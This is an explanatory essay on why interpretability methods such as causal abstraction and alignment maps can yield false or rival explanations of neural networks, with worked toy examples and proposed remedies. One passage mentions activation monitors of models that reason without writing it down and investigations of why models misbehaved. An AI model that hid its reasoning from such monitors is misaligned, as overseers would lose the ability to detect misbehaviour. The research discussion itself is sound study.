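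Stronger evidence comes from new maps that the researchers trained in the same layer to make the carry worth some other number n, from 1 to 9, instead of 10. Removing the carry from 27 + 64 should then give 90 for n = 1, or 84 for n = 7. Every map was at least 96.6% accurate. A carry is never worth 7 in addition, so the map for 7 must have created the link between the carry and the change in the answer. The map for 10 could easily have done the same. Llama may still have a real carry variable, perhaps stored nonlinearly, but the successful swaps are not good evidence for it.

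### Where the ordinary states lie

The two coordinates that the extra linear map handles form a plane, so the researchers could plot what the swaps do. For each of many points on the plane, they took a random test prompt, moved its activations to that point, and recorded how the output changed. The plots for the gender and carry maps were similar. The ordinary prompts formed two clusters, separated along one diagonal of the plane, while the output changed along the other diagonal. Both clusters lay in the region where the output didn't change.

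We can therefore move a prompt with a carry to where the prompts without a carry are, without changing its answer. If the plane really held the carry, this move should change the answer by 10. The small example with g and n behaves the same way. Replacing both coordinates of the code for "the man" with those for "the woman" gives (1, −1), and the verb stays singular. It becomes plural only if the swap replaces just one coordinate. The MLP in GPT-2 showed the same warning sign, since swapping one direction had a large effect but swapping the whole activation didn't.

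For comparison, the researchers fitted the same kind of map to a feature that Pythia-1b does use, whether the subject is singular or plural ("the key … is", "the keys … are"). Prompts with singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and those with plural subjects lay in the region that produces plural verbs. A single direction could both separate the inputs and steer the output. The suspicious pattern is therefore not just a by-product of using a more flexible map, though this is only one control case. The clusters' positions are also better evidence than the right angle between the diagonals, because a linear map can change angles.

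It's harder to say in general when two directions are unrelated. *Parasite Features* defines a false fit of this kind as one that joins "causally independent" directions, but explains independence only informally. English grammar answers the question for gender and verb number. A carry and a sum are related in arithmetic, but researchers still have to find out whether they are related in this particular network, which is what the swaps were meant to show.

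### States that the network never enters

Some false fits can be detected because the swap puts the network into a state that no input produces. In the network that outputs its input, h2 is always 0 in ordinary runs but becomes 2 after the swap. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that such states are common. Suppose a layer's ordinary states fill a disc of radius R. Combining the horizontal position of a point at the right edge with the vertical position of a point at the top gives a state about 1.41 R from the centre, outside the disc. Every possible swap stays inside the region of ordinary states only if that region is a box aligned with the swapped coordinates. In the paper's tests on real models, three common methods, including a variant of DAS on a language model with 7 billion parameters, all produced states outside the usual distribution.

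This is often harmless, for example if later layers ignore the difference or respond only to whether a value is positive. But it can also activate neurons that play no part in ordinary runs. The paper gives this example, where a score above 0 means class A and a score of 0 means class B:

```
k1 = ReLU(0.75·h1 + 0.25·h2 + 0.5·h4 − 0.5)
k2 = ReLU(h2 − 0.5)
k3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

score = k1 + k2 + k3
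```

The ordinary states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. In all four, k3 is 0. To turn a B into an A, a researcher adds the difference between the two classes' averages, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The state (0, 0, 1, 0) then becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network outputs class A, but k1 and k2 are both 0, and the whole score comes from k3. Adding the difference has activated a neuron that no ordinary input activates, yet the experiment appears to confirm that the network uses this difference. Such a change can also go unnoticed in the contexts that researchers test and alter the output in others.

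As a partial remedy, the paper adds a penalty when training the alignment map. The penalty grows with the distance between the swapped state and the average of ordinary states that have the variable values the swap is supposed to produce. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the swapped states closer to ordinary ones without lowering the IIA. In an artificial task, training on this distance alone reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, with an IIA above 0.99 either way. The resulting maps also worked better on classes they hadn't been trained on.

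However, an average is not always a safe target. In the example above, the average of the two class A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which has a score of 0, so the network would assign it to class B. The researchers warn that a hidden pathway may still be active even when divergence is lower.

Checking for unusual states would also miss some parasite features. When the woman's gender replaces the man's, the state becomes (1, 1), the ordinary state for "the women". The steering direction doesn't have to be dormant, because the network may use it all the time for other inputs. The opposite swap does produce an unusual state, with n = −3, but a researcher who tested only the first swap would miss it.

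### False fits and rival fits

A fit is false if the network doesn't work the way the algorithm describes, and non-unique if other candidates fit as well. A fit can be one without being the other. In the network that computes x − x + x, the variable has two perfect placements, and both are arguably correct. Conversely, as *Parasite Features* points out, an algorithm could be identifiable but false if it is the only one that fits a network but fits only because the map joins unrelated directions.

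In practice, false fits increase the number of rival explanations. Any direction that separates inputs can be combined with any direction that steers outputs, if the pair meets the theorem's conditions. Ten of each would allow up to a hundred combinations, whether or not the network uses any of them.

The experiments on sums found ten candidate algorithms in a single layer of Llama. In each, a variable V records the carry, and the output is the correct sum plus n times the difference between V and the actual carry, where n is a different whole number from 1 to 10 for each algorithm. In an ordinary run V equals the actual carry, so all ten give the right answer. Their outputs differ only after a swap. For example, if a swap sets V to 0 for 27 + 64, the answer is between 81 and 90, depending on n. The swaps still don't single out one algorithm, because each algorithm has its own alignment map,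 and each map makes a different change to the network.

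## When do two explanations of one network conflict?

Each of the ten carry algorithms that fit one layer of Llama describes a different change to the network, almost always accurately. The algorithms conflict only if we also take each alignment map to show how Llama itself carries a one, because the same carry can't be worth both 10 and 1.

Having many explanations is therefore a problem only if they disagree. Two high-level models that fit the same network can be related in four ways. The last column of the table shows in which of these cases Méloux and colleagues treat the models as incompatible.

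| Relation | Example | Incompatible? |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelled values | One model stores "the bits differ", the other "the bits are equal" | No |
| Coarser and finer versions | One model goes straight from inputs to answer, the other adds a step in between | No |
| Same algorithm, different places | Both models compute OR and then AND, but in different neurons | Yes |
| Different algorithms | The models compute different things on the way to the answer | Yes |

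Relabelling a variable's values does not create a conflict between explanations. The first parity algorithm stores in V whether bits 1 and 2 differ. If V records whether they are equal instead, both XOR gates have to become XNOR gates. The new version has different gates but predicts the same output after every swap, so Méloux and colleagues are right to leave such duplicates out.

Coarser and finer versions of an explanation don't conflict either, since the finer one only adds detail. But evidence for the coarse version may not support the fine one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested its circuits both by keeping only the selected connections and by keeping all outgoing connections of every component that sends a selected one. The second, looser test gave accuracies up to 85 percentage points higher. A list of components can therefore pass easily even if the specific connections drawn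 between them fail.

Two formulas for XOR illustrate a real difference between algorithms. The first, "(x1 or x2) and not (x1 and x2)", has the same intermediate values for 01 and 10, so they don't record which bit was on. The second, "(x1 and not x2) or (x2 and not x1)", has the same intermediate values for 00 and 11, so they don't record whether both bits were on or both were off. No relabelling turns one set of values into the other, and neither formula is a coarser version of the other. A layer that passes on only the first formula's intermediate values can't also be passing on only the second's.

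Researchers have also disagreed in this way about a trained network. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024), who studied the same algorithmic task. Each group proposed a seemingly valid explanation of the same model, but the two mechanisms were inconsistent with each other.

### Setting the variables of both models at once

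One way to check whether two models can be combined is to put their variables into a single model and try to set them independently. In the thirteen-neuron network for hierarchical equality, suppose one model has only the variable B1, for the relation within the first pair, and another has only B2, for the relation within the second pair. We can set each variable from a different source input in the same run, and the output is always what the full XNOR model predicts, so the two models are parts of a larger one.

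When two models place the same variable in different parts of a network, each can predict the effect of swapping its own part but not the effect of swapping both. In the small network that outputs its input x, with y = 2·h2 + h3, the variable can be placed at either h3 or the diagonal between h1 and h2. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping in the source value at either place changes the output to 5. Swapping both gives h1 = 3, h2 = 2 and h3 = 5, so the output is 9. Neither model predicts this, because in each one the variable alone determines the output.

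A larger model does predict the result of the double swap. As Wu and his co-authors pointed out, we can read the network as computing x − x + x, or P − N + Q, where P, N and Q are the three copies of x. The double swap sets P and Q to 5 and leaves N at 1, which gives 9. Both placements correctly locate a copy of x and are wrong only if they imply that there is no other copy.

Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they locate the computation in different places in the network. This rule is too strict for someone who only wants to know the algorithm. It makes more sense for someone who wants to edit or monitor a variable, since a change to one copy can fail if another copy still works. Biologists call it degeneracy when different structures can do the same job, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* applies the term to circuits. In a smaller follow-up on subject–verb agreement,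 the circuits for common and rare words again had different connections, but those connections were largely interchangeable.

### What the parity network's rivals share

The parity network fails the joint test. The first algorithm's variable V, the XOR of bits 1 and 2, is stored in neurons h1 and h2. The second algorithm's variable W, the XOR of bits 2 and 3, is stored in h2 and h3. Suppose the base input is 011, V comes from the source input 100, and W comes from the source input 010. The swap for V requires h2 to be 0, but the swap for W requires it to be 1.

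The algorithms also don't determine what the output should be. Both V and W are now 1. The first algorithm combines V with the base's third bit, which is 1, and predicts an output of 0. The second combines W with the base's first bit, which is 0, and predicts 1. Even if we ignore the sources, knowing that V and W are both 1 doesn't determine the output, because two hidden states fit, and the network outputs 1 for 010 and 0 for 101.

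Because V and W both require h2, no model that meets Geiger and colleagues' condition for constructive abstraction can contain both. So we can't think of them as two parts of the network working in parallel.

However, each algorithm can still be a correct summary. A finer model has three variables, H1, H2 and H3, which copy the three bits, and one step that takes their parity. If we group H1 with H2 and keep only their XOR, we get the first algorithm. Grouping H2 with H3 gives the second, and grouping H1 with H3 gives the third. All three are coarser versions of the same one-step account, and they simply discard different details. (The one-step account is itself a summary. The weights show that the network adds up the ones and then checks whether the total is odd.)

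The algorithms conflict if we read each as a claim about the order in which the network combines the bits. The network can't combine bits 1 and 2 before bringing in bit 3 and also combine bits 2 and 3 before bringing in bit 1. It actually adds all three at once, so neither order is right. We can see this from the weights, but not from swaps in the first hidden layer.

Two models that both fit a network perfectly can't contradict each other about what happens, because each correctly describes the effects of certain changes to the network under its own translation. Conflicts come from further claims, for instance that a variable exists only in one place, that the steps happen in a certain order, or that the network itself uses the variable. Researchers usually want to make such claims when they say they have found *the* algorithm.

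### One circuit, two sets of variables

Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example in which even the difference between relabelling and a new algorithm becomes unclear. They contrast the XNOR model, in which the output C compares B1 with B2, with another circuit:

```
D1 = XNOR(A1, A2)
D2 = XNOR(XNOR(A1, A2), XNOR(A3, A4)), computed in one step
C  = D2
```

D2 already holds the final answer, and C only copies it. Nothing uses D1. The change of variables B1 = D1 and B2 = XNOR(D1, D2) turns this model into the XNOR model, although the two seem to solve the task in different ways.

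| D1, D2 | B1, B2 | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |

Each pair of D values corresponds to exactly one pair of B values, so the recoding loses no information. B2 also keeps its usual meaning. For the input 0110, D1 is 0 because the bits in the first pair differ, and D2 is 1 because the bits differ within both pairs. B2 is then XNOR(0, 1) = 0, which means that the bits in the second pair differ.

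Interventions also have counterparts in both circuits, but a simple change in one can be a complicated change in the other. Again take the input 0110, and suppose we want to set B1 to 1:

| Change to the second circuit | D1, D2 | B1, B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| Set D1 to 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Set D1 to 1 and make D2 equal XNOR(A3, A4) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |

Setting D1 alone doesn't affect the output, because in terms of the XNOR model it changes B1 and B2 together, and the two changes cancel out. To change only B1, we have to set D1 and also replace the rule for D2 with one that ignores the first pair. The second circuit then behaves exactly as the XNOR model does when B1 is set to 1.

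If any one-to-one recoding is allowed, the second circuit therefore implements the XNOR model. Swapping 0 and 1 in one variable is also a one-to-one recoding, which everyone accepts as harmless. But the recoding used for the second circuit mixes two variables, and so changes which variables depend on which. A rule that allows only linear recodings would exclude it, because no linear function of D1 and D2 can distinguish the two states where B2 is 1 from the two where it is 0.

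Geiger and his co-authors treat this recoding as they treat other contrived maps. They count it as a minimal implementation, but judge which description explains more by how well each predicts behavior in new situations. Suppose a child who can solve the puzzle with shapes and faces now gets arrows in place of the faces. If she has a state like B2 for "these two are the same", she only needs to apply it to arrows, and the rest of her method will still work. If her method is more like the second circuit, no single state holds the relation within the second pair, so there is less reason to expect her to succeed. The two descriptions agree perfectly about the original circuit but lead to different expectations about how a system built that way would handle new material.

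### The comparison with mechanics

Philosophers of science call this kind of problem underdetermination, meaning that incompatible explanations fit all the available evidence equally well. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes underdetermination as a normal feature of reasoning from finite evidence and argues that researchers can overcome it only with further assumptions. Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility that interpretability can't avoid it, and compare the situation to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in Lagrangian or Hamiltonian terms.

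A weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k is a simple example. Lagrange's version describes the weight by its position x and velocity v. It uses kinetic minus potential energy, L = ½mv² − ½kx², which leads to the equation ma = −kx, where a is the acceleration. Hamilton's version describes the weight by its position and momentum p. It uses the total energy, H = p²/2m + ½kx², which leads to x changing at the rate p/m and p changing at the rate −kx. Since p = mv, p also changes at the rate ma, so we again get ma = −kx.

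Méloux and colleagues say that Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. The comparison only partly supports their worry. For the spring, p = mv converts one description into the other without losing anything, so this pair is more like the recoded circuit than the two XOR formulas. Many people would say that Lagrange and Hamilton described the same physics in different variables.

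Another difference from physics is that researchers can inspect every weight of a network and calculate the effect of any change, while a physicist may not know what exists beneath the observations. The researchers still have to decide which summary of these low-level facts counts as the algorithm, and further measurements won't help them decide if the summaries agree on every intervention.

### Does one explanation have to be right?

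Pluralists think that several explanations of the same system can be acceptable. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, criticize the assumption that a network has "One True Decomposition". They point to biology, where explanations of how neurons fire and how ion channels open describe mechanisms at different levels, and neither is more real. They apply this to sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that researchers train to break activations into interpretable features. A feature found with one choice of settings may split into several narrower features with another. A pluralist can accept both lists of features and use whichever suits the purpose, while the split looks like a failure to anyone who thinks only one list can be correct.

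This argument works well for coarser and finer explanations, and for the three groupings in the parity network. The two accounts in the biological example fit together because the ion channels explain how the neuron fires. The argument doesn't help with conflicting claims about the order of the same steps, which are incompatible accounts at the same level.

Even under pluralism, researchers can't assume that a network is organized at the level they chose to study. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends treating the level as a hypothesis and checking it against neighbouring levels. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers could still read task variables from the activity of a population of neurons after excluding those that individually responded to the variables. A study of single neurons alone could have missed this information. Conversely,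 researchers who find a pattern across a population should check whether a few neurons would be enough to explain the behaviour.

On the pragmatic view, an explanation only has to support prediction and control. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* connects this view with Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism. On that account, science aims for theories that correctly predict what we can observe, and accepting a theory doesn't require believing its claims about what we can't observe. Similarly, researchers could use an autoencoder's features to steer a model without claiming that these are the concepts the model uses.

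For years, the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team was to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced a focus on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on research that describes models' cognition at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss something. Google DeepMind's team had reported a similar shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

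Researchers can make these decisions about what to work on without believing that networks have no true decomposition, but the decisions do make non-identifiability less important for some purposes. If a monitor reads a model's activations and gives the right warnings, it doesn't matter that its success has two possible explanations, as long as both lead to the same warnings. But Lindsey also describes investigations into why models misbehaved, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Two explanations could both fit everything the model did and still differ on what it was "thinking".

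A pragmatist also has to care about false explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis methods found brain regions that seemed to predict whether the situations in the photographs were emotional. The paper supports a pragmatic approach to interpretability, but argues that researchers should still test explanations against explicit alternatives. It also argues that identifiability is important for understanding why findings in the field often turn out false or don't generalize.

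Realists such as Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a valid explanation to refer to real entities in the model, as well as to predict successfully. They value properties such as simplicity because they consider them signs of truth. Realism still allows the best explanation to depend partly on the researcher. The companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), says that the best explanation depends on which concepts people already have and what they want to use the explanation for. Someone who wants to make a crude change to a model needs less detail than someone who wants a guarantee about its performance.

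A recent hypothesis would make realism easier to defend. Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), published by Goodfire, argues that researchers can mostly understand a network's own neurons without first untangling them with a second network. In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues looked separately at each neuron's positive and negative activations, and estimated that about 90% of these had one main function and another 7% had two related ones. If this is right, there may be good reason to prefer explanations in terms of neurons over those that require a complicated recoding. But it wouldn't make the algorithm unique. The first hidden layer of the parity network is as clean as possible, with one neuron for each bit, and three groupings still fit it.

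Realists also disagree about what successful experiments justify believing in. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) describes one version, entity realism, which supports believing in things that scientists can manipulate, even if they doubt the theories that describe them. In neural networks, manipulation alone is weak support for such a belief. Researchers could reliably change a verb by swapping the subject's gender, although their alignment map had created the link between the two.

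Some forms of pluralism are compatible with realism. In the parity network, a realist can accept all three groupings as true summaries but reject all three as accounts of the order in which the network works. But a realist who reads each of the two XOR formulas as a complete account of what one layer passes on can accept at most one of them.

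## What could single out one explanation?

Two conflicting explanations can both pass every swap test, so choosing between them requires a further criterion. Researchers have proposed favouring explanations that are simple, account for the whole network, hold for new inputs, agree with an established theory of the task, or do well on several such criteria together. Others have proved theorems about when only one explanation can fit.

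### Simplicity

In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation. Even when one explanation has the fewest parts, the difference can be very small. The formula "(x1 or x2) and not (x1 and x2)" computes XOR with four gates, and "(x1 and not x2) or (x2 and not x1)" does it with five. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node.

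The margin also depends on how we count gates. If "a and not b" counts as one gate, both formulas need three gates. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of entities, the length of the description, and the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. These measures can rank explanations differently. Counting entities gives an elaborate part the same weight as a trivial one. Description length depends on the vocabulary we start with.

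The choice of measure can determine whether one explanation stands out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that sparse autoencoders gave unique explanations once researchers judged them by description length instead of by the number of active features. An explanation that is unique under one measure may not be unique under another, so researchers still have to justify the measure they choose.

The sparsest candidate can also be the wrong one, as the three-edge circuit for the indirect object task probably is.

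A better reason than tidiness to prefer a simple explanation is that it is more likely to be true if training favours simple solutions. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks, like people, tend to learn solutions with short descriptions. In some networks, a general algorithm gradually replaces memorized answers during training. This is a good reason to prefer an algorithm that is much simpler than its rivals, but a weak one when the difference is a single gate. It doesn't help with the parity network, because the three ways of pairing up the bits are equally simple.

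### Accounting for the whole network

A circuit can reproduce a behaviour while leaving out parts that also contribute to it. Wang and colleagues therefore used two further checks on their circuit for the indirect object task. Let M be the whole network, C the circuit, and F a score for how well the remaining components do the task:

```
Complete: for every set K of components in C,
          F(C without K) is close to F(M without K)

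Minimal:  for every component v in C, there is some set K of
          other components in C for which F(C without K) is
          far from F(C without K and v)
```

The completeness and minimality checks single out one circuit in the network that makes two copies, a and b, of one input bit and joins them with OR. Three circuits get every answer right: one with only a, one with only b, and one with both. The circuit with only a isn't complete, because if we remove a from both the circuit and the network, the circuit fails but the network still works, since it has b. The circuit with only b fails the check in the same way. The circuit with both copies is complete, and it is also minimal, because removing either copy makes a difference once the other is gone.

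In larger networks the result is less clear. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that accuracy, completeness and minimality conflict, so there may be no circuit that satisfies all three. The number of sets to check also doubles with every added component, so researchers have to use approximations.

For algorithms, the corresponding requirement is full constructive abstraction, which all three parity algorithms meet in the first hidden layer. All three still fit the network if we also assign the neurons of the second hidden layer to the output variable. An algorithm can cover every neuron without preserving every detail, because many neuron states can correspond to the same value of a variable.

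*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues that researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Someone who copies activations from one run into another usually assumes that the chosen components cover all the causal pathways, that the copying doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit, and that the score measures the property of interest. Stating these assumptions doesn't rule out any rival explanation, but it shows readers which ones the experiment could not have detected.

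### New inputs

Geiger and colleagues think generalization matters most in choosing between explanations. They doubt that we could ask for more than a fit under some alignment map if we only wanted to explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs for one system at one moment. But researchers observe only a small sample of a system's behaviour, can rarely list every input that belongs to a task, and may want to know what the system will do after further training. Contrived maps are a poor guide to behaviour that hasn't been observed, because nothing ensures that states chosen to match the old swaps will also give the variables the right values on new inputs.

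In an encouraging result, Huang and colleagues (2025) used linear maps to locate an algorithm's variables in a network and then predicted how well the network would do on variants of the task. If the task is to say whether a price lies between two numbers, a variant might give the price in Turkish lira. The network tends to answer correctly when it applies the algorithm it already uses to the new input, and the variables help researchers tell whether it has done so.

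Predicting the model's mistakes is a different test from repeating the swaps on new inputs, which exposes only some false fits. The map that tied a sentence's sentiment to its topic passed the swap test, but it would be less likely to predict which sentences the model misjudges, since the topic has little to do with the model's mistakes. A variable that the network stores but never uses could still predict the mistakes well if it is always wrong on the same inputs as the variable that the network does use.

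A small puzzle shows why success on the tested inputs guarantees nothing about the next one. Take a network with two inputs:

```
h1 = x1      h2 = x2      y = h1
```

Suppose researchers test the network only on 00 and 11. Their candidate algorithm copies the second input into a variable V and outputs V, and they place V in h1. All four possible swaps give the predicted output. But on the input 10, the algorithm outputs 0 and the network outputs 1. The algorithm is wrong about which input causes the output, and it was also wrong on 00 and 11, where no test could reveal the error.

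We could add the condition that the explanation applies only when x1 = x2. It would then never make a wrong prediction, but it would still be wrong about which input matters.

More tests make such mistakes less likely but don't rule them out. If an algorithm fits a network on a finite set of inputs, we can always describe another network that behaves identically in every tested run and swap but gives a different output on an untried input of our choice. So researchers can't generalize from tested inputs to untested ones without assuming something about what kind of network they have. In this tiny example, they can read the weights and see that h2 doesn't feed into anything.

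Generalization doesn't separate the parity algorithms either. The network has only eight possible inputs, and the algorithms agree on all of them.

### Constraints from theory

English grammar was enough to show, without more data, that something was wrong with the map that made a subject's gender control the verb. The position paper *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes using such knowledge systematically. It argues that the space of possible alignment maps is essentially unconstrained, and that linguistic theory can supply explicit constraints that experiments could refute. Its case studies come from phonology, the study of sound patterns, and morphology, the study of how words are built.

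The English plural ending, for example, sounds like "s" in "cats" and like "z" in "dogs", depending on whether the sound before it is voiced (made with the vocal cords vibrating). The past tense works the same way, with a "t" sound in "walked" and a "d" sound in "begged". Phonologists explain both patterns with a single voicing feature. If a network trained on speech has a variable for voicing, a map that researchers find using plurals should also work for past tenses without further training, while a map that fits only the nouns it was trained on would not.

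A theory about people may not apply to the network, though. A model trained only on text gets the same letter at the end of "cats" and "dogs" and may not need to represent voicing. If no map meets the constraint, the network may do the task another way. Linguists also disagree, and their theories would support different constraints. For some tasks, such as predicting how a protein folds, there may be no theory detailed enough to use.

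### Weighing several virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend judging explanations by many virtues at once. Besides simplicity, these include accuracy on known data, fruitfulness (success on data that weren't available when someone proposed the explanation) and unification (connecting several observations). They also want explanations to be hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. They define a score for an explanation E,

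hv(E) = log P(data | E) − complexity(E),

and call E hard to vary if no small edit to it raises this score.

This definition discourages patching up a failing explanation with exceptions, but more than one explanation can satisfy it, because two very different explanations can each be better than everything close to them. The virtues can also conflict, as when a more accurate explanation is less simple. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest looking for explanations that no alternative beats on one virtue without losing on another, but many explanations may qualify.

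Some researchers see particular promise in compact proofs, which test accuracy and simplicity together. This method turns an explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. Running the network on every input gives the tightest guarantee, but it takes a long time and requires no understanding. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof with a guarantee nearly as tight. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees of this kind for much larger models.

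Unification may be the most useful virtue for eliminating rivals, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that research on circuits neglects it. Suppose the parity network had another output, z, for the parity of the first two bits alone:

```
z = ReLU(h1 + h2) − 2·ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1)
```

An explanation now has to account for both outputs. The algorithm that pairs bits 2 and 3 fails to do so with the base 000 and the source 011. Its variable W is 0 for both inputs, so it predicts that replacing h2 and h3 with their source values will change nothing. The parity of all three bits stays at 0, but z changes from 0 to 1. The algorithm that pairs bits 1 and 3 fails in the same way with the source 101. The only explanations that still fit are the algorithm that pairs bits 1 and 2 and the finer account that it summarizes.

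Large models use the same components for many tasks, so requiring one explanation to cover several behaviours could eliminate many rivals. Méloux and colleagues experimented on networks that compute several logic gates, but they counted the explanations for each gate separately, so their results don't show how many rivals this requirement would eliminate.

### Learning the variables from data

All these requirements compare candidates that someone has already proposed. Causal representation learning tries to find the variables themselves. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) pointed out that most research on causality takes the causal variables as given, but a camera records pixels, not variables of interest such as the positions of objects.

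*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) connects this field to interpretability. Researchers in the field usually assume that some meaningful variables c produced the observed data x through an unknown function g, so that x = g(c). They aim to recover c from x.

Singling out one explanation is impossible without further assumptions. Suppose an encoder r turns the data into a code, and a decoder q turns the code back into the data. For any invertible function a, the encoder a∘r and the decoder q∘a⁻¹ reconstruct the data exactly as well as r and q do. If one code has one coordinate for speech and one for music, a second code may mix speech and music in both coordinates and reconstruct the data equally well. Preferring sparse codes helps, but several sparse codes can have nearly the same score.

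More varied data can reduce the ambiguity. Joshi and colleagues describe an autoencoder trained on pairs of examples that differ in some concepts. If the pairs vary enough, the method provably recovers the concepts, except for their order and scale. But if two concepts, such as sentiment and topic, always change together, the method can't separate them.

Results in this field therefore usually identify the variables up to some remaining freedom. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for the set of candidates that the evidence can't distinguish, and argue that how large it can acceptably be depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to steer a model towards a concept may only need the right subspace, while someone who wants to edit a single fact needs the individual variable.

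### Freedom within blocks

One kind of remaining freedom is harmless for causal abstraction. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study representations in which each high-level variable has its own block of coordinates. They assume that both systems are deterministic, that the blocks are known, and that the high-level model is an exact constructive abstraction with one variable per block. They ask which invertible recodings of the state preserve every abstraction possible on these blocks.

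The answer is exactly those recodings that change each block separately and then rearrange the coordinates, provided that researchers keep track of where each block has gone. Anything that mixes blocks breaks at least one abstraction. For example, let x1 and x2 be two blocks of one bit each, and recode them as

y1 = x1 XOR x2,  y2 = x2.

Computing x1 now requires both y1 and y2, so the variable for x1 no longer has its own block. Setting x1 to 0 means setting y1 to the value of y2, which isn't fixed. The recoding that turned one circuit for hierarchical equality into the XNOR model mixed two variables in much the same way.

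The theorem resolves some apparent disagreements. If two researchers' alignment maps differ only within blocks or in the order of coordinates, the maps support the same high-level claims. However, the theorem doesn't determine the blocks. The parity network can be divided by grouping h1 with h2 or by grouping h2 with h3, and the theorem applies equally to both divisions.

Zaghw and colleagues also tried to transfer interventions between separately trained autoencoders. They generated artificial data from two pairs of numbers, and each autoencoder had a two-dimensional block for each pair. Only four of ten autoencoders reconstructed the data well enough to use. In those four, edits translated from a reference autoencoder changed concepts with normalized errors of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.007 in the reference itself. This was a favourable case, because the autoencoders' design matched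 the way the data were made and the researchers used labelled examples to find the concepts.

### Discovering an abstraction without a candidate

In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the high-level model from the low-level system alone. They assume that a few factors carry all the influence between low-level variables. Each factor is computed from some of these variables and helps determine others. A neuron may belong to several factors, which constructive abstraction doesn't allow.

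Their key assumption is that every factor has anchors: at least one variable that feeds only that factor, and at least one that depends only on that factor. A small example shows why this helps. Suppose neurons a, b and c influence neurons d, e and f, with a 1 for each connection:

| | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The rows for a and c are minimal because no other row has only some of their 1s. Under the anchor assumption, minimal rows belong to anchors, so one factor feeds d and e, and another feeds e and f. The minimal columns are d and f, so one factor reads a and b, and the other reads b and c. Because a connects to d but not to f, the factor that reads a and b must feed d and e. No other pair of factors with anchors gives this table.

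Saulus and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The connections determine the factors uniquely, except for their order, but leave the factors' values open to any one-to-one relabelling. If each factor is a weighted sum of the neurons it depends on, plus a constant, only its scale and offset remain open. They also prove that the resulting high-level model is a causal abstraction of the low-level one.

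This approach singles out one explanation of the parity network's middle step. Every neuron in the first hidden layer connects to every neuron in the second, so there is one factor between them. If this factor is a weighted sum, it must be h1 + h2 + h3, up to scale and offset, because the neurons k1, k2 and k3 depend only on that sum. The variable is therefore the number of ones, which is what the network computes, and this rules out all three pairings of bits.

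The pairings fail because a factor has to determine the value of every neuron it feeds. The algorithm that pairs bits 1 and 2 has all the same values for 000 and 110, but k1 is 0 in one case and 2 in the other. Requiring more detail makes the explanation unique here. An account that had to predict every neuron in a language model would probably not be a short algorithm.

### Do trained networks meet the assumptions?

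Trained networks are unlikely to meet these assumptions exactly. If two factors link one layer to the next, a neuron that feeds only the first factor must have no connection to a neuron that depends only on the second. In a standard layer, every neuron connects to every neuron in the next, so the assumption can hold only if training leaves some weights at zero or researchers ignore small weights.

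Saulus and colleagues consider anchors fairly reasonable in large systems. Biologists can recognize some cell types by genes that are active only in those cells, and a large network may likewise have a few neurons that serve a single concept. Cammarata's findings on single-function neurons would make this more plausible. But the theorem requires such neurons for every factor, on both the input and the output side, and researchers must know the number of factors in advance. Learning the connections from data requires further statistical assumptions, such as the absence of hidden common causes.

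In simulated systems with built-in anchors, a perfect correlation between the learned and true factors was possible in theory when at least some of the mechanisms were linear. The average correlation in those cases was 0.83, though results varied considerably between systems.

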